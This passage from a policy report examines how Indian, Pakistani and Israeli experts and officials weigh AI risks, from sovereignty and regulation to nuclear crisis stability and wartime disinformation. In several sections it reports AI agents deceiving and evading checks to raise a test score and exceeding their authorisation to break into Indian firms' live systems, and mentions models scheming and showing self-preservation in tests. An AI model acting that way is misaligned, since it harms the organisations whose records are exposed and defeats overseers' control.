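A supplier, or its government, could also end the service. In June 2026 S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), raised this risk in Washington. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that he wanted protection against "abrupt cutoffs" before India built models such as Anthropic's Claude into its digital infrastructure. The American side offered trusted partners consistent access. Such an assurance is useful, but it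 leaves the decision to the United States, and India would need the assurance most during a dispute with Washington.

Some Indian thinkers want India to compete at the frontier. Waslekar and colleagues quote Ram Madhav, a thinker in the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, who expects countries with "deep tech power" to control the new world. They also quote the scholar Kanti Bajpai, who believes the United States and China are competing to control science and technology for the next 50 to 100 years, and that India is lagging. This ambition looks distant given India's budget. The government allotted $1.2 billion to AI for 2024 to 2029 and announced a further fund of about $12 billion for AI and other emerging technologies. Waslekar and colleagues think China may invest $350 billion.

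Official policy aims more modestly to make India the "use case capital" of the world, with applications in farming, health, education and public services. India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 reflected this aim. In the Carnegie India podcast *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar 2026), the American guest, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, recalls half a million visitors and conversations about crop yields, public services and jobs. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, focused much more on the dangers of the most capable models.

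### *India's AI Gambit* and the two kinds of sovereignty

Waslekar and colleagues at the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, wrote their report to broaden that agenda before the summit. Pankaj Saran, a former deputy national security adviser who now leads the think tank NatStrat, wrote the foreword, and Alok Joshi, chairman of the government's National Security Advisory Board, launched the report. People in the security establishment were evidently willing to hear the argument, but nothing shows that any of them adopted it. According to the published account of the launch, Joshi's own message was that India should learn from the low costs and responsible methods of its space programme.

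Waslekar and colleagues write in the report that Indian policymakers want economic development and mainly fear losing *national* sovereignty to the foreign companies that supply their technology. They write that AI investors in the United States and China want to speed up scientific discovery and mainly fear the loss of *human* sovereignty, meaning people's power over AI.

Krishnan's request in Washington supports the report's account of India. The report's account of the United States is less convincing. It says the main American fear is losing control of AI, but elsewhere it describes American technology leaders who want no constraints on AI, even at the risk of extreme danger to humanity.

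The contrast still helps the paper present loss of control in terms that Indian officials already care about. The paper argues that if superintelligent systems emerge without global safeguards, India may be caught between the United States and China, with no influence over rules on which its survival depends. An official who doubts that machines will ever escape control might still accept that India should have a say in how others guard against that risk.

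Waslekar and colleagues call four kinds of AI system "totally unacceptable". Sundeep Waslekar, the lead author, gave a somewhat different list of four risks at the launch.

| AI system that could... | Printed report | Waslekar's speech | Likely source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help make chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes | People who misuse it |
| Undermine cybersecurity on a large scale | Yes | No | People, or the system itself |
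| Manipulate people on a large scale | Yes | No | People, or the system itself |
| Disrupt nuclear weapons | No | Yes | People, or the system itself |
| Copy itself or escape human control | Yes, together with deception | Yes, as two separate risks | The system itself |

The change matters because two of the four categories in the speech concern loss of control, compared with one in the printed list. The speech also adds nuclear weapons, which hardly appear in the printed discussion of AI risk. A government that wanted to ban imports based on these categories would need to know which list to use.

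The paper makes a fairly detailed case about biological weapons. Terrorists who attack India have usually had to smuggle people and material across a border. The paper suggests that AI could help an extremist group design a pathogen more cheaply and with less expertise. India's dense population, porous borders and weak rural health services would help it spread. Readers may doubt how much AI would help such a group, but the paper lays out each step of the argument so they can dispute it.

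The case on loss of control has no comparable chain of steps. Waslekar and colleagues write that a highly capable system might pursue goals that conflict with human values, and they mention deception, self-replication and repeated self-improvement, but they do not explain how one would lead to another or why a system would begin any of them. They rely mainly on the authority of others, including the more than 200 experts who called for international "red lines" in September 2025 and the 120,000 people who signed a call to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The most India-specific evidence is an unnamed business leader's remark that India should prepare even if AGI had only a 10% chance of arriving by 2030.

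This part of the report therefore draws heavily on Western warnings. This does not make it wrong, since most of the relevant evidence was in American and British laboratories. But an Indian official who distrusted those warnings would find little independent reason here to change his mind.

### What the authors ask of the National Security Council

Waslekar's recommendations are more original than his diagnosis. He wants the National Security Council, the body of senior ministers that advises on security, to meet urgently on whether India can stop or regulate imports of models that pose any of his four risks. He would also require a national security assessment for every model developed in or imported into India, and set up a unit to follow new threats "hour-by-hour". The printed report adds exercises on AI-enabled bioweapons, cyberattacks and "autonomous escalation", and a parliamentary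 debate.

MeitY, the ministry that leads on AI, has a mandate to promote digital technology. Waslekar and colleagues think a short-term approach suits that ministry but endangers national security. They also complain that India has no institution equipped to study misaligned models, whose goals differ from what their developers intended. The government founded the IndiaAI Safety Institute in early 2025. The institute works through a network of universities and other partners, has no enforcement powers and concentrates on problems such as bias and the labelling of AI-made content.

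Moving the subject to the National Security Council would have a drawback too, because the council works in secret and outside scientists would find it harder to check its judgements. Waslekar and colleagues partly address this by also asking for a parliamentary debate.

Their most ambitious proposal is to impose strict entry barriers on any model that risks "out of control" behaviour, "even distantly". They believe India's 900 million customers give it the bargaining power to do so. One example they give is India's 2023 decision to require licences for imported laptops, after which Apple, Dell and Lenovo sped up local assembly.

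The laptop case is weaker support than it looks, because a manufacturer can move an assembly line, but no developer yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced model will stay under control. If India applied the test strictly, it might have to exclude most of the leading models, including those to which Krishnan sought guaranteed access five months later. *India's AI Gambit* calls for both protection from foreign models and secure access to them, but does not say which should take priority when they conflict.

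### The Brahmastra analogy

In February 2026 Vivek Chadha of the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA) made a more philosophical argument in the institute's *Dealing With the Artificial General Intelligence Brahmastra*. The defence ministry funds IDSA, but according to a disclaimer the views are Chadha's own.

Chadha compares AGI with the Brahmastra, the most powerful weapon in the Indian epics, which only a few warriors know how to use. In the *Mahabharata*, the teacher Drona entrusts it to his son Ashwatthama, who fires it in anger. Arjuna fires his own in reply, but recalls it when he sees what the two weapons could do. Ashwatthama does not have the skill to recall his. Chadha believes the world is now in the period just before someone fires the weapon.

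He describes more steps in how people would lose control than *India's AI Gambit* does. In his account, AGI becomes more intelligent than people and learns to improve itself. Because it directs its own learning, people can no longer predict or steer its development. It forms its own view of its interests, including self-preservation. It may then change its security protocols, copy itself and deceive people.

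The weak step in Chadha's argument is the move from learning to self-interest. A system could become very good at chess or chemistry without caring whether it continues to exist. AI safety researchers usually answer that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Chadha gives neither this argument nor any other. In his footnotes he cites a *Forbes* column on self-learning, an essay by the American physicist Anthony Aguirre on catastrophe and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that prominent scientists signed in 2023. He draws on an Indian epic, but takes his account of what AGI would do largely from Western writers.

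The analogy also describes two different dangers, loss of control and misuse. Ashwatthama's inability to recall his weapon resembles loss of control. But the weapon has no aims of its own, and the fault lies with an angry man and the father who trusted him. When Chadha turns to remedies, he asks how to keep the weapon from an Ashwatthama. That addresses misuse, but a wise and disciplined owner would not help much if the system itself had stopped obeying. His main proposal, an international task force modelled on the one that fights money laundering, would at least bring governments together on both problems.

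Chadha writes that experts disagree only about when AGI will arrive, but Waslekar and colleagues had reported a month earlier that many Indian experts question whether it will arrive at all. He recommends India as a leader for the task force because India is outside the rivalry between great powers. Patil and Rawat, who treat keeping pace with China as an imperative, would probably find that hard to accept. Chadha does not discuss how India's military might use AI or what a system beyond control could do to a nuclear crisis, which is surprising in a defence institute's brief.

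Chadha was right to expect deception, but the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 otherwise differed from the scenario he described. OpenAI's agents used evasion and deceit to get a better score on a test. They had not redesigned themselves, and METR's investigators did not trace the attack to a drive for self-preservation.

### The argument for present harms

*India's AI Gambit* also covers Indian sceptics at length. Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan, a researcher on technology ethics, tells its authors that India's real AI risks are biased data, misuse of surveillance, opaque governance and fragile supply chains. He says existential risk "will never be central to India's discourse" because India's challenges are practical. Jai Asundi, who directs the Center for Study of Science, Technology and Policy, points to unequal access between cities and villages, and doubts that AI can benefit everyone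 when many people cannot access it.

Srinivasa Chakravarthy, who heads a neuroscience laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, compares AI with nuclear energy. He says nuclear energy has posed an existential threat since scientists discovered it, and adds, "But we are still there, too!" He thinks a technology's outcome depends on the culture of the people who use it.

His colleague Mitesh Khapra also appears among the sceptics, but his argument concerns bias in language models. He thinks people "over-worry" about it, because many useful applications do not raise the problem. Narayanan puts biased data high on his list of real dangers, so the two disagree about present harms. But both are impatient with a safety debate that they think no longer reflects how Indians would use AI.

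Western writers have made the distraction argument too. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), by an American analyst, warns that worries about superintelligence could draw money and attention away from existing problems and push AI policy into security forums, where civil society and less powerful countries have little say. The second concern applies directly to the proposal to give India's National Security Council a central role.

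Waslekar and colleagues concede that the concern about access is valid but argue that it leaves out long-term dangers to national security. They dispute the view that humanity always learns to manage its technologies, citing wildfires, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the COVID-19 pandemic.

These examples show that rich countries can fail badly, but Chakravarthy could answer that people survived all of them. A better reply would be that engineers learned from nuclear accidents because a damaged reactor does not try to prevent repairs. People might not have the same chance to learn from an AI system that hid its faults or resisted correction.

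Much of the dispute is about whether India could make any difference. If American and Chinese companies will decide how safe frontier models are, Indian money probably does more good in village clinics than in research on runaway AI. Waslekar and colleagues answer that India's market power gives it influence. The sceptics could also ask why Indian taxpayers should solve a problem that foreign companies have created, but if India leaves the problem to those companies, it has to rely on them to solve it.

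In Singh and Cuéllar, Cuéllar takes a position between the two camps. He thinks the rest of the world won't join a safety agenda without a conversation about farming and jobs. He also says governments don't take loss of control seriously enough, and points to models that have schemed or shown signs of self-preservation in controlled tests.

### Loss of control in the 2025 guidelines

Waslekar and colleagues regard the government as more far-sighted than India's scientists. They cite as evidence MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, released on 5 November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras headed the drafting committee, so the scientists and policymakers partly overlapped.

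According to the government's official summary, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the guidelines committee listed "loss of control over AI systems" among the risks, alongside malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, market concentration and threats to national security. It recommended mandatory human oversight and safeguards against loss of control in "sensitive and critical sectors". These statements are more direct than anything in India's reply to the UN earlier that year.

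The passage on control is short, and the rest of the document favours light regulation. One of its seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution when other things are equal. The committee thought existing laws could cover many AI risks and encouraged voluntary measures, though PIB admits that voluntary frameworks lack legal force. The title of a news report reposted by LexisNexis sums up the policy: *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025).

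In December 2025 Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, described the guidelines as stricter than that, telling parliament that they do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI, according to Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). But the guidelines create no new law, so they can forbid very little by themselves. Waslekar and colleagues also make them sound tougher, with examples that include "robust kill-switch protocols", though none of the official summary's five recommendations on reducing risk mentions kill switches.

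Human oversight in critical sectors would protect a hospital or power company that uses AI, so it suits a country that mostly applies models made elsewhere. But it would not protect an Indian organisation from a model that the organisation had never bought and that a foreign developer was still testing.

### After the break-ins of 2026

That gap became important within a year. India's IT ministry had begun to reconsider its approach before the Hugging Face incident became public. On 4 July 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reported that Krishnan thought India might need a dedicated AI law as the risks changed, with cyber threats and deepfakes among the concerns.

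In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) reject both popular explanations of the summer's Hugging Face attack, that the agents "went rogue" and that they only did what their training rewarded. They ask why OpenAI was running such a large group of agents in an environment that could not contain them. Part of their answer is that investors have put huge sums into frontier AI on the promise of AGI, which gives laboratories a reason to move quickly. When OpenAI switched off the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, nobody had adequate monitoring in place.

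This is a better argument about loss of control than either of the texts from early 2026 makes, because it starts from a documented case and doesn't assume anything about what a superintelligent machine would want. Ravindran and Joshi call for independent checks on AI systems, tiered rules on access and mandatory reporting of incidents. They consider India's guidelines well designed but think the country lacks experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". This criticism is significant because one of them led the drafting of the guidelines.

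The government's first reaction was calmer. On 21 September, IT ministry sources saw no reason for India to slow down, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They were concerned about safety but said that such incidents already had to be reported. Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026) adds that the ministry was tightening the reporting rules and distinguished India's work on applications from worries about frontier models abroad.

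Many commentators accepted that distinction. Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) argued that India had to build computing power, models and safeguards while foreign companies debated a slowdown. Analysts interviewed by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA for *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) considered adoption and its consequences a more immediate concern for India than an existential threat.

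People in the industry disagreed about regulation. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured called for an independent regulator with the power to investigate incidents and delay unsafe releases. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, replied that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models", so a blanket law would burden start-ups. He favoured binding rules for companies' use of AI in areas such as hiring and credit, with voluntary standards for model development until an Indian laboratory trains a frontier-scale model or a deployed system causes systemic harm in India.

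On 15 October, the national cybersecurity agency CERT-In disclosed that AI models being tested had entered the live systems of Indian organisations and read confidential records. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) calls the disclosure India's first official account of such behaviour. The developers had told CERT-In that their agents "exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks". CERT-In did not name the developers or the victims.

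None of the organisations had noticed. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026), every case became known when a developer reviewed its own tests and reported what it found. Developers may have missed other cases or chosen not to disclose them.

The agents acted outside their instructions, which is one of the two elements of loss of control. The other is that developers cannot stop them. CERT-In's account does not show whether the developers could have done so at the time, although they evidently learned of the break-ins only afterwards. The harm seems to have been modest. But the cases undermine the ministry's distinction between Indian applications and foreign frontier models, because a company could be a victim without building or using any AI. Mangalwedhe's rules for deployment would not have covered these cases either.

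They also support the link that Waslekar and colleagues drew between human and national sovereignty. When foreign developers lost track of their agents, India depended on those same developers to find out. The Straits Times describes the disclosures as voluntary, so the reporting obligation that ministry sources mentioned in September may not have applied to foreign laboratories.

Officials and experts have mostly treated the episode as a cybersecurity problem. CERT-In reported it alongside separate cases in which criminals used free AI tools to break into Indian systems, sometimes in hours instead of days. In Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026), experts concluded that such controls are needed. Better defences would help against both criminals and agents that exceed their instructions, and India can build them without anyone's permission.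 But they do not address why agents do this, which only the developers can correct.

Regulation is moving more slowly. A week before CERT-In's disclosure, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the time had come to regulate AI, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026). He promised a consultation paper within a month. Safety was one of its themes, but he singled out deepfakes as the danger, calling them a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Two months later the paper had not appeared. The ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

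## How Indian and Pakistani experts rate the dangers

India's debate after the break-ins of 2026 was mostly about foreign companies, regulation and cybersecurity. A smaller group of specialists in India and Pakistan studies how AI could affect a nuclear crisis between the two countries, and their concerns are much older. In a statement published in January 1988, ten years before both countries tested nuclear weapons, the Indian minister K. N. Singh warned the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that nuclear command systems were "in danger of becoming increasingly automated".

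Topychkanov (2020) recalls Singh's warning in the introduction to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a volume of essays for SIPRI. The volume's eight contributors, from South Asia and elsewhere, saw both benefits and dangers. AI could make a state feel safer by improving early warning, nuclear command and the physical security of its weapons. But the same advances could help a rival find those weapons. A government that doubted it could still retaliate after a first strike might then adopt a more aggressive nuclear posture.

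Neither country's armed forces used much AI at the time, so the contributors did not think AI could cause a nuclear war in the foreseeable future. Most still wanted governments to act early, though they disagreed about whether to seek a binding treaty or begin with regional talks and more openness.

Topychkanov also notes that researchers in India and Pakistan generally avoid discussing how their own country might come to use its nuclear weapons, or how the security of those weapons might be breached, because they could seem to be exposing weaknesses. A questionnaire can overcome some of that reluctance, since respondents reveal little by giving a score from 1 to 7.

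### The BASIC survey

In July and August 2024, the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank, used British government funding to survey specialists in regional security and new military technology. It invited 109 specialists, and 44 answered: 13 Indians, 20 Pakistanis and 11 people from outside South Asia (Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio 2025, *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia*).

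They judged 11 technologies, four of which were military uses of AI. The others were quantum technology for command and surveillance, missiles with several separately aimed warheads, hypersonic cruise missiles, missile defence, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and two kinds of anti-satellite weapon.

Respondents answered six questions about how each technology would affect crises between India and Pakistan, such as whether it would provoke or deter an attack, strengthen or erode nuclear command, and give leaders more or less time to decide. They answered on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), so 4 is neutral. BASIC published average scores for crisis prevention and for crisis management.

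| Use of AI | Prevention: Indians | Prevention: Pakistanis | Prevention: others | Management: Indians | Management: Pakistanis | Management: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command and surveillance | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Information warfare, including deepfakes | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Weapons, including targeting and drones | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
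| Cyber operations, both attack and defence | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

Information warfare has the lowest score of the four in every column. Repussard and colleagues describe its perceived effect on crisis prevention as "extremely negative", which is too strong for scores about a point and a half below neutral. They also write that respondents thought it would harm crisis management more than prevention, but the published scores are lower for prevention. The respondents seem to have worried more about forgeries starting a crisis than about forgeries circulating during one.

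The neutral score for command and surveillance is harder to interpret because the published averages don't show whether everyone expected little effect, or some expected better warning of attacks while others feared better targeting. The 20 Pakistanis were no more pessimistic about this use of AI than the Indians, although Pakistan's government warned the UN a few months later that it could tempt a state into a counterforce strike.

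The Pakistani respondents also worried more about other technologies than about AI. They gave their lowest score for crisis prevention, 2.3, to hypersonic cruise missiles. For crisis management, they gave the same score to non-kinetic anti-satellite weapons, which jam or deceive satellites without destroying them.

### Three patterns in the answers

Respondents judged the more mature of the 11 technologies more harshly. Repussard and colleagues suggest that a new technology inspires hope, and that people pay more attention to its dangers once armed forces begin to use it. Quantum technology for command and surveillance, which neither country is close to fielding, scored between 4.2 and 4.8 with all three groups.

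The explanation is plausible, but the survey compared different technologies at a single moment, so it cannot show that opinion of any one technology worsens as it matures. Anti-satellite weapons may have scored badly simply because leaders rely on satellites in a crisis. Missiles with several warheads do not fit the pattern, as respondents thought them mature but rated them less harshly than other mature technologies. Repussard and colleagues suspect this is because neither side seems far ahead.

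Respondents also rated how advanced each technology was in the two countries. Both nationalities generally put India ahead, except that in AI for information warfare each group thought the other's country was ahead. BASIC attributes this to governments showing off missiles but not advertising disinformation. Another, simpler reason may be that people notice propaganda aimed at them and are less likely to recognise their own side's.

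The third pattern is what Repussard and colleagues call strategic bias, a tendency to think better of a technology when one's own country has it. India is well ahead of Pakistan in missile defence and hypersonic cruise missiles, and Indian experts rated both higher on crisis prevention. They gave missile defence 4.1 and hypersonic cruise missiles 3.6, while Pakistani experts gave them 3.1 and 2.3.

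The AI scores show little sign of this bias. Indian and Pakistani experts differed by half a point on how AI-enabled weapons affect crisis prevention, and by no more than 0.2 on everything else in the table. BASIC's general finding that Pakistanis saw almost all the technologies "much more negatively" therefore does not hold for AI. The two groups largely agreed about which uses of AI were dangerous.

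### What the survey could not measure

BASIC already knew many of the respondents or found them through its network, and it acknowledges that they may not represent wider opinion. Because BASIC organises dialogues between Indians and Pakistanis, its network probably includes few of the hardliners who would refuse to attend one.

The groups were also small. If one of the 13 Indians had scored a technology three points lower throughout, the Indian average would have fallen by more than 0.2. Respondents could skip technologies they did not know well, so some averages may come from fewer people. The low rating for information warfare is fairly reliable because all three groups gave it one. Most of the other differences between the AI scores are too small to support firm conclusions.

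A larger sample would not have shown whether these experts worried about loss of control, because BASIC gave them a definition of each technology, and its four AI definitions all describe tools that serve the armed forces or governments using them. The definition of AI-enabled weapons includes "autonomous operation", but as a way to make weapons more effective.

One question did cover whether a technology could erode nuclear command, as a system that disobeyed its operators certainly would. But a low score could equally reflect fear of hackers or bad data, and respondents who had loss of control in mind could say so only in an optional comment box.

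### The Manama dialogue

In November 2024 BASIC brought Indian and Pakistani experts together in Manama, Bahrain, to discuss the results. This was a track 1.5 dialogue, an unofficial meeting that officials also attend in a private capacity. Participants chose five of the 11 technologies to examine more closely, including AI for information warfare and for cyber operations. They left out AI for weapons and AI for command and surveillance, although these uses are the most likely to involve letting AI decide when to use force.

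The subject came up indirectly. In its account of the meeting, BASIC warns that fast-moving information could overwhelm leaders, who might then rely more on AI advice, and that AI has recommended brinkmanship in some simulations. At a second dialogue, in Istanbul in February 2025, participants discussed an AI adviser that might recommend escalation because it was "seeking to win the crisis". This is close to loss of control because the system would be pursuing an aim its users might not share, but a person would still have to decide to follow its advice.

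Much of the Manama discussion was about intentions. One participant said their country's quantum computing work was no threat because it was meant to protect against cyberattacks. A participant from the other country was not reassured, and pointed out that the same technology would make cyberattacks more effective.

Repussard and colleagues found this reasoning on both sides. People who consider their own country peaceful assume that its rival knows this, so they take the rival's alarm as a sign of hostility. The researchers compare this with a 1983 remark by the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, that the Soviet Union need not fear America's planned missile shield because "they know perfectly well that we will never launch a first strike".

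Missile defence shows how such assumptions can fuel an arms race. India describes its interceptors as protection. Pakistan fears that India could attack first and then use the interceptors to stop the few missiles Pakistan had left. Pakistan therefore develops missiles with several warheads to overwhelm them, and India sees those missiles as weapons for a first strike. AI for cyber operations could set off a similar reaction, because software that finds weaknesses in a country's own networks can also find them in its neighbour's.

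Misunderstanding is only part of the problem. Effective missile defence would weaken Pakistan's ability to retaliate, whatever India intended. India says it needs new technology because of China, so a concession that reassured Pakistan could leave India more exposed to a stronger rival.

Participants from both countries feared that deepfakes could start a crisis or make one worse. Repussard and colleagues cite an earlier source for this concern, Saima Aman Sial's chapter on Pakistan in the 2020 SIPRI volume. Participants also hoped that AI could help governments detect false material quickly.

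They were confident that what one of them called a "culture of restraint" between India and Pakistan would continue, but the two countries were at war six months later. BASIC attributes the restraint to several things, including stories that let both sides save face and outside powers that step in to control escalation.

### Fabrications in the May 2025 crisis

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India attacked sites in Pakistan on 7 May, Pakistan retaliated, and the two sides agreed to stop fighting on 10 May. Because the crisis began with a real massacre, it provides little evidence about whether a forgery could start one, but it does test the later steps of the disinformation threat model, from belief in a forgery to retaliation.

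There were many forgeries. In *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected 1,200 posts for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH) in Washington. The table gives some of their examples and a video examined in Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025).

| False claim | Side it favoured | Material used | How far it went |
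|---|---|---|---|
| Indian strikes had ruined Rawalpindi's stadium | India | AI-generated image | 9.6 million views for one post |
| Pakistani jets had been shot down over Bhuj | India | Flight simulator footage | 2.2 million views for one post |
| Pakistan's army chief was under arrest and Indian forces held Islamabad | India | Unsupported news reports | Several Indian news outlets |
| Pakistan had a radiation leak | India | Old hospital photographs and a forged letter | Prominent accounts on X, after the ceasefire |
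| Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had praised Pakistan's air force | Pakistan | Apparently an AI-generated page | Pakistan's foreign minister quoted it |
| Pakistan had captured the Indian pilot Shivangi Singh | Pakistan | AI-generated images and videos | Many accounts on several platforms |
| Donald Trump had accused India of breaking the ceasefire | Pakistan | AI-altered video from 2020 | 344,000 views on Facebook |

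On both sides, the most common method of spreading false claims was to relabel old footage, often from Gaza, Ukraine or an unrelated accident. AI played a smaller part. The false reports of a coup in Pakistan spread simply because news outlets were willing to run them.

AI does give forgers one advantage. Fact-checkers can often trace old footage to its source, but a newly generated image has no source to find. The post with the stadium image still had no correction when CSOH published its study. Only 73 of the 437 posts on X that Khan and colleagues examined had a user-written correction note.

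*Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, recorded about 1,100 posts containing disinformation, hate speech or AI-made material, most of them from Indian accounts. AI content from Pakistani accounts included invented battles and sexualised images of Indian women in the armed forces. Indian accounts shared AI videos of Pakistani politicians begging for water and AI content presenting Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, as a hero. The two studies are not independent, because CSOH supplied the foundation's Indian data. The foundation's researchers say they did not try to measure the effect on public opinion.

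### Did the forgeries affect decisions?

Some false claims reached people in power. Kiren Rijiju, an Indian government minister, shared a report that the navy had attacked Karachi's port, illustrated with a photograph of a 2023 exercise. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, used the invented newspaper article to claim success in the conflict. Geo News' *Fact-Check* confirms that he quoted it in the Senate, and the Free Press Journal's *Pakistan FM Quotes Fake Telegraph Article Praising PAF In Senate* dates the speech to 15 May, five days after the fighting stopped.

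Disputed claims could also come from ministers. On 8 May Pakistan's information minister, Atta Tarrar, announced that Indian border posts had raised white flags, and officials released a video in support. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) reports that Indian users responded with pictures from a different video to suggest that Pakistan was lying.

General Anil Chauhan, then India's Chief of Defence Staff, said that the armed forces spent 15% of their operational effort countering false stories, mostly from Pakistan, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Narratives Consumed 15% of Army's Time During Operation Sindoor*. The Wire's *Armed Forces Diverting Resources to Fight Misinformation Is a Matter of Concern* objects that many of the people responsible were inside India. This matches the pattern in BASIC's survey, where each side was more aware of the other's information warfare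 than of its own.

Both governments changed their social media policies, but these changes concerned censorship and propaganda, not the use of force. India ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts, according to Arab News' *No truce in India-Pakistan disinformation war*. Pakistan lifted a long ban on X, a move that media in both countries described as a way to counter India's version of events.

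*Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a SIPRI paper (Wan, 2026), makes one of the strongest claims, that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly with a direct nuclear confrontation. Wan supports this with one paragraph based on two press articles, one about sensational coverage and one about Chauhan's remarks, and does not name any decision that disinformation changed. The paper also warns that similar efforts could hide the facts of a battle "more successfully" in future, which suggests that they had limited success in 2025.

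*The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink* (Khan, 2025) makes the bolder claim in its title. The CSOH study behind the essay shows in detail what people posted and broadcast, but it doesn't show how any of it influenced a military order.

India's army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, has since played down the nuclear danger. The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pakistan nuclear clash* (2026) reports that he said in January 2026 that Pakistan's director of military operations had made no nuclear threat in phone calls with his Indian counterpart, and that nuclear talk came only from Pakistani politicians. Dwivedi has an obvious interest in presenting the operation as safe. If his account is right, though, the two militaries had a direct channel that did not depend on what was circulating online.

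None of these accounts identifies a strike that either government ordered because of a forgery, but the records of such decisions are secret, so there may have been one. Disinformation could also have had a more gradual effect, by making the public angrier and compromise harder. It may even have helped to end the fighting, because a government can stop more easily when its supporters believe it has won. BASIC counts such face-saving stories among the sources of restraint, though a public that believes its army is about to take Islamabad might instead demand that the fighting continue.

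The false story with the clearest nuclear implications, that radiation had leaked in Pakistan, spread on the night of 12 May, two days after the ceasefire and too late to test any of this. If it had spread during the fighting, Indians and foreign governments might have believed that India had hit a nuclear weapons site. Pakistan's commanders, at least, could have checked their own sites.

A government can usually find out fairly quickly whether a stadium in its own country is still standing or its army chief is under arrest, but it would have much more trouble checking a forged order that appears to show the other side preparing its missiles for launch.

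## Israel and Iran: AI in war, surveillance and targeting

Indian and Pakistani experts mostly ask what AI might do in the next crisis between their countries. Israel and Iran have already fought two wars, in 2025 and 2026, in which the attackers used AI to help choose targets. Israeli authors write about these systems from the side that uses them, while Iranian officials discuss them from the side being targeted.

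Most Israeli security writing on AI is about the risk of losing a technological lead. Another concern, more prominent abroad than in Israel, is that software leads the army to kill the wrong people and exposes officers to prosecution. Worry about AI as a danger in itself has come mainly from journalists, academics and one company that tests AI models, and much less from the defence establishment.

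### The fear of losing the lead

In August 2025 a government committee under Yaakov Nagel, a former acting national security adviser, concluded that leadership in AI is "not a strategic option but an existential necessity". It recommended spending 25 billion shekels (more than $7 billion), most of it on a state-owned supercomputer with about 60,000 advanced processors. It also wanted Israel in the top five of an international AI index. The government adopted the report that September, according to The Jerusalem Post.

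The existential risk the committee had in mind was that Israel might not survive without the best AI. In the Western debate on AI safety, the term usually refers to a risk that AI poses to humanity. Israel has fewer people and less territory than its enemies, so its planners have long relied on better weapons and intelligence to compensate. Anyone who thinks this way will probably see a proposal to slow AI down as giving up Israel's main protection.

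That November, Ariel Sobelman and Michael Genkin attacked the committee's plan in *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*, published by the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank at Tel Aviv University. The "AI abyss" in the subtitle refers to the danger of wasting money. They found that two of the three main rankings had wrongly counted a ministry document on AI principles as an official national policy, which in their view fully explains Israel's apparent rise in 2024. A government could therefore climb the rankings by publishing plans it never carries out. Sobelman and Genkin would rather spread computing power across universities, a small government centre and private companies. They agree with the committee that AI is vital to Israel's military edge, but they do not discuss whether a very capable system could endanger its owner.

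Officers make a similar case from battlefield experience. In *Comradeship, Daring and Guile* (2026), published in the Israeli army's journal, Reserve Colonel D.B.D. and Major Kim Bar argue that before October 2023 the army planned for limited wars on two fronts, but then had to fight a long war on many fronts against enemies who were learning as they fought. They doubt that the army can grow enough to cope, so they want it to use AI in everything from maintenance to command. They call its present approach inadequate because it uses AI only in niches and leaves AI out of its broad strategy for building forces.

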